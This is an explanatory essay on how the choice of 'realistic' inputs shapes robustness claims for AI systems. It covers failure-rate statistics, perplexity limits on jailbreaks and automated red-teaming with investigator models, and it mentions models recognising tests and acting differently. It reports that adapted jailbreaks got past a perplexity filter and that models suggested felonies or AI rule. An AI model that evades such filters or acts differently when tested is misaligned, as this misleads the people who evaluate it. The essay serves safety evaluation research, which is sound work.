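# Which Inputs Count as Realistic When AI Systems Are Tested for Robustness

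## What a robustness claim says and where the choice of inputs enters

Robustness, in artificial intelligence, is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Developers test for it before they release a system, some laws require it, and researchers publish scores for it. In most tests, someone picks a collection of inputs, runs the system on them and counts the failures. A failure might be a misread X-ray, a wrong sum, or a chatbot's recipe for a poison. The count depends heavily on which inputs are picked. A language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text, might fail on one request in a hundred thousand from ordinary users and on two in five from people trying to make it fail, and both figures can be correct. Researchers disagree about which inputs count as realistic, and therefore about which figure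 to rely on.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, but could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. Whether that model is robust depends on what it is supposed to be robust to. Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a relation between four things: what should stay stable (the target), what varies (the modifier), the range over which it varies (the domain) and how much the target may change (the tolerance). A target is robust if it changes by no more than the tolerance for every value of the modifier in the domain. For the eye clinics, the target would be diagnostic accuracy, the modifier lighting, the domain the range of lighting in actual clinics, and the tolerance perhaps two percentage points. Because the definition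 covers every value in the domain regardless of how often it occurs, lighting that occurs one day a year counts as much as lighting that occurs on most days.

Few people dispute that a robustness claim must specify certain details. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the main ones "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and criticize European rules for specifying neither. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no metric or threshold. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted when they wrote defines it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system does. Narrower definitions are limited because evidence from one kind of change does not carry over to every other kind, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements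 for AI Robustness Auditing*. A classifier that keeps its accuracy on grainy images may still lose it in fog. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), all robustness analysis depends on some human decisions, starting with what counts as a "small" change.

The range of inputs that a robustness claim could cover is unusually wide for a language model, because an input is everything the model reads before it replies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two inputs. One is a short description of a scenario in which a successor will replace the model tomorrow, and the model has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. The other presents similar news as an agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) might encounter it, in an office email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety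 policy and a file listing. They argue that answers to the short description are poor evidence of how an agent would act in the office, though they concede that the question is still open empirically.

### Three forms of the claim

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. The elicitation probability of an input x, written p(x), is the probability that a single sampled answer to x shows the failure being tested for. It is often above zero for inputs that look safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures at every setting in its experiments, including a rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness. Estimates based on only a few answers per prompt were near zero, but they settled at a higher level with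 more sampling.

A failure rate averages p(x) over inputs from some distribution D:

P(fail | x drawn from D) = the sum, over all inputs x, of D(x) · p(x)

D is the reference distribution, the weighted set of inputs that the claim covers. If the claim is about future use, D should match the deployment distribution, the inputs that the system will receive in use.

The failure rate weights each input, whereas a worst-case claim concerns the largest p(x) for any x in a permitted set S, regardless of how often anyone sends that x. In image research, S is typically every picture that differs from a given photograph by less than a fixed amount. Claims that combine the two approaches are common. "Robust risk", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, starts from ordinary data and lets an adversary change each item within a permitted set, so it needs both a D and an S. *Non-Parametric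 Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) compares the usual adversarial definition, under which no permitted change may alter the prediction, with a probabilistic one that measures how often a random permitted change leaves the prediction the same. A classifier that gives a different prediction for one permitted change in a million fails the adversarial test but scores 99.9999% on the probabilistic one.

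The third form is the chance of at least one failure in n uses. If the uses are independent and each fails with probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)^n

At one failure per hundred thousand requests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over a thousand requests, 63% over a hundred thousand, and above 99.99% over a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this calculation, in which each request has its own elicitation probability. They note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even a test whose inputs come from exactly the right distribution can therefore miss a failure that is nearly certain to occur in use.

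A worst-case score is more cautious than an average only if S is broad enough, and deciding how broad to make S is a judgement about inputs. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) show this in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* for control theory, the engineering of systems that keep machines stable. For some problems, a worst-case design exists only if the engineer first leaves some feasible cases out of S, and those cases can carry more risk than a probabilistic design openly accepts. Averages also depend on the choice of inputs. Roughgarden (2020) warns in *Distributional Analysis* that an algorithm built for good average performance can overfit to the distribution its designer assumed. In practice, testers compute both kinds of score on a finite sample. Removing the single hardest example would probably change a worst-case score, as *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier*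 (2020) observes, and the mean also shifts with how the tester drew the examples.

### What a test without failures establishes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs from D and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of runs of n inputs would include at least one failure, so 3/n serves as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no complications.

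Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit is useful for common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a tester needs about 3,000 prompts to push that chance below 5%.

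The limit is an upper bound and a poor estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. For example, anyone who multiplied 0.57% by a million requests would plan for 5,700 failures without evidence that any would occur. The rule also assumes independent draws, but test authors often write many prompts from a few templates. By Kaur's arithmetic, if a test consists of families of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, its effective size is about 29% of its nominal size, so 520 prompts provide as much information as roughly 150 independent ones.

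Testing more prompts can fix a sample that is too small, but not one drawn from the wrong distribution. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the distribution the tester drew from. Kaur shows this with a simple construction in which all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never reaches and users almost always do, so the test finds no failures while users meet them constantly. Unless the tester adds some assumption that links test inputs to real ones, zero failures on the test place no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The usual candidate for that assumption is that the test inputs are realistic.

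### Four meanings of "realistic"

People who call an input realistic may mean that it is frequent, so that similar inputs often occur in use. Testers estimate this from production traffic (the recorded conversations of a deployed system's real users) or from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. People may also mean that the input is plausible, so that a reader would believe somebody could send it. Security researchers more often mean that an attacker could produce it under a given threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Testers who worry that a model behaves better when tested mean that the model cannot distinguish the input from real use.

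An input can easily be realistic in one sense but not in another. An attacker could find a string of apparent gibberish that gets a model to give a forbidden answer, but such a string is rare and most readers would find it implausible. A neat story about a corrupt manager and an incriminating email may seem plausible to a human reader even though the model recognises it as a test.

They also differ mathematically. Frequency gives a distribution, which weights inputs by how often they occur, so it supports a failure rate. Plausibility gives only a set. Judges can sort inputs into believable and unbelievable, or score them out of ten, but those scores don't measure how often the inputs occur. Reach also gives a set, but the missing weights matter little there because the attacker chooses which input to use, and the natural claim is about the worst case. Indistinguishability constrains each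 input but doesn't determine how many of each kind to include. If a test contained only genuine conversations in one rare language, the model might classify every one as real use, but the failure rate would still describe almost none of the system's traffic.

If a test's author chose inputs for their plausibility, the weights behind the resulting percentage must therefore come from something else, usually the habit of counting every test item once. The percentage would change if the author wrote twice as many items of one kind.

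### One event, several probabilities

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single event belongs to many classes at once, and that its probability differs from class to class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a rodeo that most people entered without paying. Among all attendees, 99% did not pay, compared with 10% of the former Boy Scouts and 33% of the Canadians. One attendee, Alfred, is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which class we use.

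Hans Reichenbach's answer, in the twentieth century, was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That fails for Alfred. He is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo, so that class has no reliable statistics, and the two wider classes overlap without either containing the other. In general, no finite body of data singles out one class. Many philosophers took this as an objection only to frequentists, who define probability as a proportion within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival accounts face versions of the problem as well, unless they leave unexplained why probability should guide action. He proposed treating probability as fundamentally conditional, always the probability of one thing given another. This removes the apparent contradiction in Alfred's case but leaves open which condition a person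 should act on. In much the same way, Freiesleben and Grote's blanks remove apparent contradictions between claims that a system is "robust" but leave open how the blanks should be filled.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made about many cases at once. If two statistical models both fit the data but disagree about many people, those people form a group, and measuring the outcomes in that group will show that at least one model is wrong. This would help a developer predict which logged requests will fail. It does not settle which requests a robustness claim should cover, because the method needs an agreed population to sample, and the population for a robustness claim is in dispute.

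### A million requests

An invented log of one million chatbot requests shows how large the effect is. The requests are of four kinds, and the failure rate of each kind is known exactly, which it never is in practice.

| Kind of request | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 988,990 | 0.001% | 9.9 |
| Odd but honest (typos, rare languages) | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
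| Harmful and plainly worded | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Crafted attacks | 10 | 40% | 4 |

The whole log produces about 119 failures, a rate of 0.012%. The odd but honest requests make up 1% of the traffic and 84% of the failures. As in Alfred's case, the probability we give depends on the group we choose. A misspelt question in a rare language has a 1% chance of failing if we class it as an odd request, and a 0.012% chance if we class it as a request from this log.

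Suppose a tester keeps only text to which a language model assigns a high probability, which drops the odd requests and the crafted attacks. About 15 failures then remain among 989,990 requests, and the failure rate falls to 0.0015%. The system looks eight times more reliable, although it has not changed. If human judges instead discard the harmful requests and the crafted attacks because they think nobody would really write them, the rate barely falls, to 0.011%. But the nine failures they discard are all the ones that came from harmful requests or attacks, so the test no longer covers that category of risk.

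These averages are little use for predicting what happens when an attacker uses a crafted attack. At 40% per try, ten independent tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%, while an ordinary user who sends a thousand ordinary requests has about a 1% chance of meeting a failure. The 99.4% figure holds only if the tries are independent. Suppose instead that four of the ten attacks always work and six never do. An attacker who picks one at random and keeps repeating it has a 40% chance of success, but one who tries all ten is certain to succeed. Both cases give the same 40% average over attacks, but sampling each attack repeatedly can distinguish them.

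Random sampling from the log would reveal this slowly. A sample of 25,000 requests would contain about three failures on average, but has a 78% chance of including none of the ten crafted attacks. Kaur likewise treats deployment as a mixture of ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks with their disguised variants, and recommends that evaluators report how far their test inputs are from each component. For the invented log, it would be sensible to publish the four rows, because readers can compute any of the summary figures from them but couldn't reconstruct them from the 0.012% figure alone.

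A robustness result describes the particular product tested. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who makes an alignment claim (roughly, a claim that a system acts as people intend) should specify the level at which they gathered the evidence: the model itself, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over an interaction, or the deployed system with its users and oversight. They imagine two clinical tools that run the same model. One passes a doctor's question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first tool answers directly and the second requests more information, but no test of the model alone could detect this difference.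 In their experiment with three leading models, over 180 transcripts, a prompt that instructed the models to help users check their answers raised one model to the top of the scale for doing so and left another's score unchanged. A tester therefore cannot assume that a change to the system around a model will make another model safer because it did so for the first.

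## Realistic as likely under a language model

A language model can assign a probability to any text. It processes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear. If the model was trained on text that resembles what users write, this product estimates D(x), the weight that input x should carry in a failure rate.

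The practical case for this approach is strong. A developer can score a million candidate prompts without reading anyone's private messages or hiring anyone to judge them. Two laboratories that use the same public model will get the same score for the same prompt, so they can compare results. A search program can also include the score in its objective to look for likely inputs that cause failures. Before a system launches, it has no user logs, so likelihood may be the developer's only estimate of how often an input will occur.

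### Perplexity

The probability of a whole text is awkward to use directly, because it shrinks with every token. Take an ordinary request of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4. Its total probability is (1/4)^100, or about 10^−60. Eight tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1/1,000, have a total probability of 10^−24, so by this measure the gibberish is far more likely. Perplexity corrects for length by taking an average per token:

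perplexity = (1 / (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N))^(1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens and P₁ to P_N are the probabilities the model assigned to them. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25, its total probability is 1/400 and its perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four or five equally likely tokens. The ordinary request has a perplexity of 4 and the gibberish has one of 1,000, which is the order most people would expect.

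A text's total probability is, at least in principle, a frequency, since it estimates how often exactly that text should turn up. Dividing by length to get perplexity loses this property. A text of 17 tokens and a text of 100 tokens can both have a perplexity of 4, although the longer one is about 10^50 times less probable. Perplexity therefore can't be used to weight inputs in a failure rate. A limit on perplexity only defines a permitted set, like the set S in a worst-case claim.

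Averaging over a whole input can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Eight tokens of gibberish inside 192 tokens of ordinary text might raise the perplexity of the whole only from 4 to 5. To detect the gibberish, a tester has to measure short stretches separately.

### A perplexity limit for comparing attacks

The most developed use of such a limit comes from research on jailbreaks, inputs that someone has crafted to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks contain gibberish and others read like persuasive prose, and researchers had measured their fluency in different ways or not at all. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed one limit for all of them. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and they used pairs. They counted pairs in about a trillion tokens from Dolma,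 a public corpus, drawing on web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. The probability of a token given the one before it is then

P(second | first) = count of the pair / count of the first token

with one added to each pair's count so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. They compute perplexity over every run of eight tokens in a prompt, which deals with the problem of hidden bursts. The prompt is within the limit if no run reaches 38,276. They chose that threshold so that 99.9% of eight-token runs from held-out natural text would pass, and about the same share of prompts passed in a separate collection of instructions.

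This limit is lenient because a run of text can pass even if the pair counts predict it slightly worse than uniform random guessing would. The tokenizer, from Meta's Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so such guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000.

Although much better language models exist, a table of token-pair counts needs no specialised hardware, and anyone can look up which pair pushed a prompt over the limit. The score is also the same whichever model is under attack, whereas perplexity differs between models. Longer N-grams separated natural text from jailbreaks less well, because most longer sequences never occur even in a trillion tokens.

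Boreiko and colleagues then ran five attack methods on ten models, using 300 harmful requests. Without a limit, the strongest method succeeded on 89% of requests on average. When they applied the limit and left the attack unchanged, its success rate fell to practically zero. When they adapted the attack to stay within the limit, it succeeded 82% of the time. The second strongest method's success rate fell from 28% to practically zero, then rose to 24% after adaptation. The three methods already designed to produce fluent text averaged 22%, 13% and 10% without the limit, and 19%, 13% and 10% after adaptation.

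Without adapting the best attack to the limit, a tester would have reported that the limit defeats it entirely. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the rise from zero to 82% is a good reason to distrust any likelihood limit that nobody has tried to work around. Once adapted, the strongest gibberish attack still beat every method designed for fluency, which counts against the common argument that such attacks are too unnatural to matter.

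Tightening the threshold reduces attack success. On Llama 2 7B, one of the older models, the strongest attack's success rate stayed around 25% or lower when the threshold let through only 95% of natural text. But that 95% refers to runs of eight tokens, and a 30-token prompt contains 23 such runs, so well over 5% of benign prompts could have at least one run that fails.

### What the limit excludes and admits

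Boreiko and colleagues also applied the limit to translations of the 300 harmful requests. It rejected only one of the 300 in English, but 69% in Finnish, 60% in Hungarian, 52% in Polish, 38% in French and 29% in German. The pair counts don't measure harm, so the limit would presumably reject harmless Finnish requests about as often. A robustness score restricted to inputs within this limit would therefore omit most of what Finnish speakers write.

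The rejection rates were zero for Korean and Chinese and 0.3% for Japanese, which is strange because the corpus is officially English-only. Boreiko and colleagues cite differences in word structure and tokenizers built around English as reasons. The formula probably contributes too, because it divides each pair's count by the count of the first token. German text breaks into Latin-letter fragments that are very common in English, so an unfamiliar pair gets a tiny probability. Korean tokens are rare in the corpus, so the divisor is small and even an uncommon pair can get a fairly high probability. If that is right, a low score for a Korean request is not evidence that such requests are frequent.

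Whether the limit excludes computer code depends on the corpus. Dolma includes a large collection of code, so common code should pass, while code in an obscure programming language might not. For a rough estimate of the effect of typos, suppose each of the seven pairs in an eight-token run has a probability of 1 in 100, and a misspelling turns two of them into pairs with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The perplexity rises from 100 to about 2,700, which is well within the limit. With two separate misspellings in the same run, four pairs are affected and the perplexity reaches about 72,000, which exceeds the limit. The limit would therefore admit text from a careless typist but might exclude text from someone with severe dyslexia or a beginner in English. In the invented log of a million requests, odd inputs like these from honest users produced 84% of the failures.

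Of the 300 harmful English requests, 299 pass because a harmful request can be written in common words. So the limit restricts phrasing but has almost no effect on what people can ask for.

Defenders of the limit can reply that its purpose is to compare attacks on equal terms, which doesn't require it to describe real inputs accurately. Boreiko and colleagues call it a threat model and use it alongside a measure of the computing power each attack needs. This defense seems right for comparing attacks, where a shared rule matters more than an accurate one, and pair counts are a better shared rule than a model's own perplexity. When they tested the strongest attack on Llama 2 7B under each kind of limit, it succeeded 62% of the time in both cases, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the perplexity limit. They argue that the extra computation gives a false sense of security,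 since an attacker with more computing power gets the same result.

The reply works only if the claim stays comparative. Boreiko and colleagues also describe their threat model as checking whether a jailbreak is likely to occur in the distribution of text, so a reader could easily take "82% within the limit" as a statement about what happens in use, a reading that the Finnish result alone rules out.

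### Likely text and typical text

An input can be unrealistic because it is too likely, but a perplexity limit sets only a maximum and so doesn't exclude such inputs. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Statisticians call a sequence typical if it has about the expected number of tails, which here is ten. A sequence with ten tails has a perplexity of 1.38, while 100 heads has a perplexity of 1.11. A realistic sequence has a perplexity close to 1.38, and one far below that is as suspicious as one far above. Language behaves similarly. For example, a phrase repeated fifty times has very low perplexity, but few users send one.

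Image researchers found a version of this problem in 2019, when Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Le Lan and Dinh later made the more basic objection that the density of a continuous quantity depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Every size has the same density if we describe the tiles by side length, but small tiles have the highest density if we describe the same tiles by area. So even a perfect model of the density does not determine which images are abnormal.

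Researchers mostly stopped using the raw likelihood. Some divided it by the likelihood under a second, more general model, and others corrected it for how well an image compresses. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of typicality, which checks whether the likelihood of a batch is close to the average for the training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disputed typicality as the explanation for the house-number result, arguing in 2021 that the result came from errors in the models' estimates.

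Le Lan and Dinh's objection concerns densities, so it does not apply directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens and has probabilities instead. But perplexity has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of one in a trillion. The sentence's perplexity is 1,000 under the first model if that model's tokenizer splits it into four tokens, and 10 under the second if that model's tokenizer splits it into twelve. A perplexity threshold therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the tokenizer.

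One way to avoid unusually likely text is to draw texts from the model at random instead of scoring them. Random draws are typical of the model by construction, just as a long series of tosses of a coin biased towards heads will usually include some tails, even though all heads is the most likely sequence.

### Models that write the prompts

Most random draws would not cause a failure, so researchers train models to write prompts that do, and try to keep the results natural. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigators", language models that receive a description of some behaviour and write a prompt to produce it in a target model. The training objective rewards three things: the probability that the target gives the wanted response y to the prompt x, the variety of the prompts, and their fluency, which is the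 probability that the target model itself gives to the prompt. If all three have equal weight, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

P(x) · P(y | x)

with both probabilities taken from the target. This is Bayes' rule. It answers the question "given that the model produced this response, what was the prompt?", on the assumption that prompts arrive as often as the target model would write them. "Realistic" here means likely under the model that is being tested.

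How strongly this definition favors likely prompts depends on the weights. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set the weight on variety to 0.6 and the weight on fluency to 0.1. The optimum of that objective depends on P(x) only through its sixth root, so a prompt that is a million times less likely than another is penalized by only a factor of ten. Much of the pressure towards natural text probably came from the investigators' earlier training. They began as ordinary language models, and for the harmful-request experiments they first trained on WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Even so, some prompts don't read like something a user would send. One example, from a round of training that succeeded on 80% of harmful requests, misspells "exactly" twice.

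The choice of training text affected how well the attacks worked on a model that the investigator had not trained against. With WildChat, the best of 25 prompts per request succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in training, and on 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with entirely synthetic conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama but fell to zero on Claude. They had worried that WildChat contained jailbreaks written by people, which an investigator could learn from. If so, the more realistic data made the attacks stronger partly because it included real users' jailbreaks.

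Other prompts from investigators were quite ordinary. Trying to get a model to repeat the myth that red angers bulls, one investigator asked about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use to provoke the bull. Likelihood seems a reasonable guide to realism for this kind of input, since anyone curious about bullfighting might ask the same question.

### The propensity bound

Training an investigator is hard when the behaviour is rare. If the target misbehaves once in a thousand responses, almost every attempt scores zero and the investigator has little to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, introduced the propensity bound to address this problem. The method samples responses from a modified version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts for how likely the original target was to give them (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering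 Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*).

The bound follows in two steps. Let M(y | x) be the probability that the original target gives response y to prompt x, let q(y | x) be the same probability for the modified version, called the proposal, and let s(y) be a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the response shows the behaviour. The quantity of interest is the target's average score on that prompt:

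A(x) = sum over y of M(y | x) · s(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) turns this into an average over the proposal's responses:

A(x) = average over y drawn from q of [M(y | x) / q(y | x)] · s(y)

Because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), it follows that

log A(x) ≥ average over y drawn from q of [log s(y) + log M(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

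The right-hand side is the bound. Suppose the target has only two bad responses, with probabilities of 0.08% and 0.02%, so that A(x) is 0.1%. If the proposal generates each of them half the time, the bound is 0.08%. If it generates them in the target's own ratio of four to one, the bound is exactly 0.1%. Any bad response that the proposal never generates drops out of the sum, which can only lower the result, so it is still a valid lower bound. The method needs a score that stays above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

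One could also stop after the first step and estimate A(x) itself by importance sampling, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does for unsafe responses. The estimate is right on average but can be very unstable, because each response is weighted by the ratio M/q, which is a product over all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each token, always in the same direction, they differ by a factor of nearly 200 million after 200 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that a proposal can reach the rare behaviour through text that is unnatural for the original model. It then misses the ways the original would actually reach that behaviour, and the weights become extremely large.

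Unlike the investigators' fluency term, the bound concerns how likely a response is once someone has sent the prompt. This is close to what the elicitation probability measures, and it does not include how likely anyone is to send the prompt. *BLOOM-WILT*, a pipeline for multi-turn conversations, also applies likelihood to responses. It elicited more of the behaviour than a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 settings, without making the target's output less probable than the baseline did, and overturned the previous safety ranking of the models. A ranking can therefore depend on how hard the tester searched, even when the responses are equally natural.

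3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that features Transluce, calls the prompts realistic and ordinary-seeming, which describes how they read. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann says its methods find situations that may produce a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. She looks to real user data and simulated users to gauge that likelihood.

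The same caution applies to *WeirdChat*, a catalogue that Transluce released in July 2026. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues automatically searched six open-weight models and collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. When the same prompts were sampled many times, the behaviours occurred between 1% and nearly 100% of the time. These rates are elicitation probabilities, and converting them into a failure rate would require knowing how often users send such prompts.

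### Categories in place of prompts

A prompt longer than a few words will probably never recur word for word, so its frequency is close to zero however natural it sounds. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of query instead. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many users could send queries that fit it, in many different wordings.

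One study collected 1.4 million public user queries, from WildChat among other sources, and used a language model to describe each one by ten attributes. It trained one model on this data to write categories and another to write queries within a given category. A search then looks for categories whose queries make a target model break a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. One of the study's two search methods trains only the model that writes categories, so the search cannot tune a query's wording to exploit a quirk of the target. A query counts as realistic here if it is a random draw from a model of what users write, given its category.

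For comparison, Rahn and colleagues drew categories at random, which they liken to simulating a deployment. In every setting they tested, with 102,400 queries per run, both searches found much worse categories than random drawing. For Llama 3.1 8B and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst category had an average score of 2.9 with random drawing and 11.7 with the better search. The scores come from a model trained on pairwise comparisons, and a gap of 8.8 on its scale means odds of several thousand to one that the higher-scoring response is the worse violation.

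Many of the categories the search found looked like jailbreak attempts. Rahn and colleagues wanted failures that would surprise an innocent user, so they added a filter that penalises queries that ask too openly for bad behaviour. With the filter, they found that Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies, such as staging accidents for insurance, when users asked for ten "grey market" business ideas in the car trade. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when users asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. These findings are valuable, but they depended on the filter to keep the queries innocent, because a model of what users write will also produce the queries that malicious users write.

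The argument that such failures will occur in use depends on the category's share of traffic multiplied by the failure rate within it. Rahn and colleagues acknowledge both factors, but their search scores only how bad the responses are. The search can therefore raise the score by adding attributes, each of which makes the category smaller. If one query in 20 had each of four attributes, and the attributes were independent, one query in 160,000 would have all four. A service with a billion queries a day would still receive about 6,000 such queries daily, so the argument still holds for the largest deployments. A hospital's internal assistant with a thousand queries a day would receive about two a year.

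The generators cannot supply the missing share. Rahn and colleagues removed duplicate queries and some spam before training. This is sensible if the aim is variety, but it discards information about how often people send the same query. To turn one of their categories into a failure rate, a developer would have to count how many of its own users' queries fall into that category.

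## Realistic as sampled from what users sent

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has less need to guess what users will send, because it has a record of what they sent recently. In production traffic, each kind of request appears as often as users sent it, including kinds that no test author would have invented. Developers can also use this traffic to make forecasts they can check. If a developer predicts from its logs that a new model will give some kind of bad answer 20 times in 100,000 replies, it can release the model and count the bad answers. The other definitions of "realistic" don't allow this by themselves, because they can't produce a rate without logs.

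### The operational profile

Software engineers had the idea of matching tests to actual use long before chatbots. In 1993 John Musa, who worked on the reliability of telephone software, described the operational profile, a complete list of a system's operations with the probability of each. Musa (1999) illustrated it with a telephone service in which answered voice calls without a pager made up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and faxes 15%. A tester who followed that profile would run about 15 fax tests in every hundred, even if faxes had never caused a problem.

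Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the idea to language models and distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often faults will cause failures. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

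Zhao concludes that two people can use the same model and experience different reliability. In the invented log of a million requests, for example, someone who always writes in a rare language sees the model fail a thousand times as often as someone who sends only ordinary requests. Anyone who gives an operational profile therefore needs to say whose use it describes, whether that is all of a product's users together, one hospital, or one person.

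### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Logs record how the old model answered, whereas a developer about to release a model wants to know about the new one. OpenAI's method for this, Deployment Simulation, keeps the old conversations and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

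1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (this is the conversation prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
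4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and take the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grading procedure on real traffic and compare.

The method replays one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

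The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. An earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes; their forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay and registered a revised set on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

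### How the forecasts did

The first comparison was with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Both methods predicted whether each category of harmful content would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

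That gap somewhat overstates the difference. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change and was scored as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

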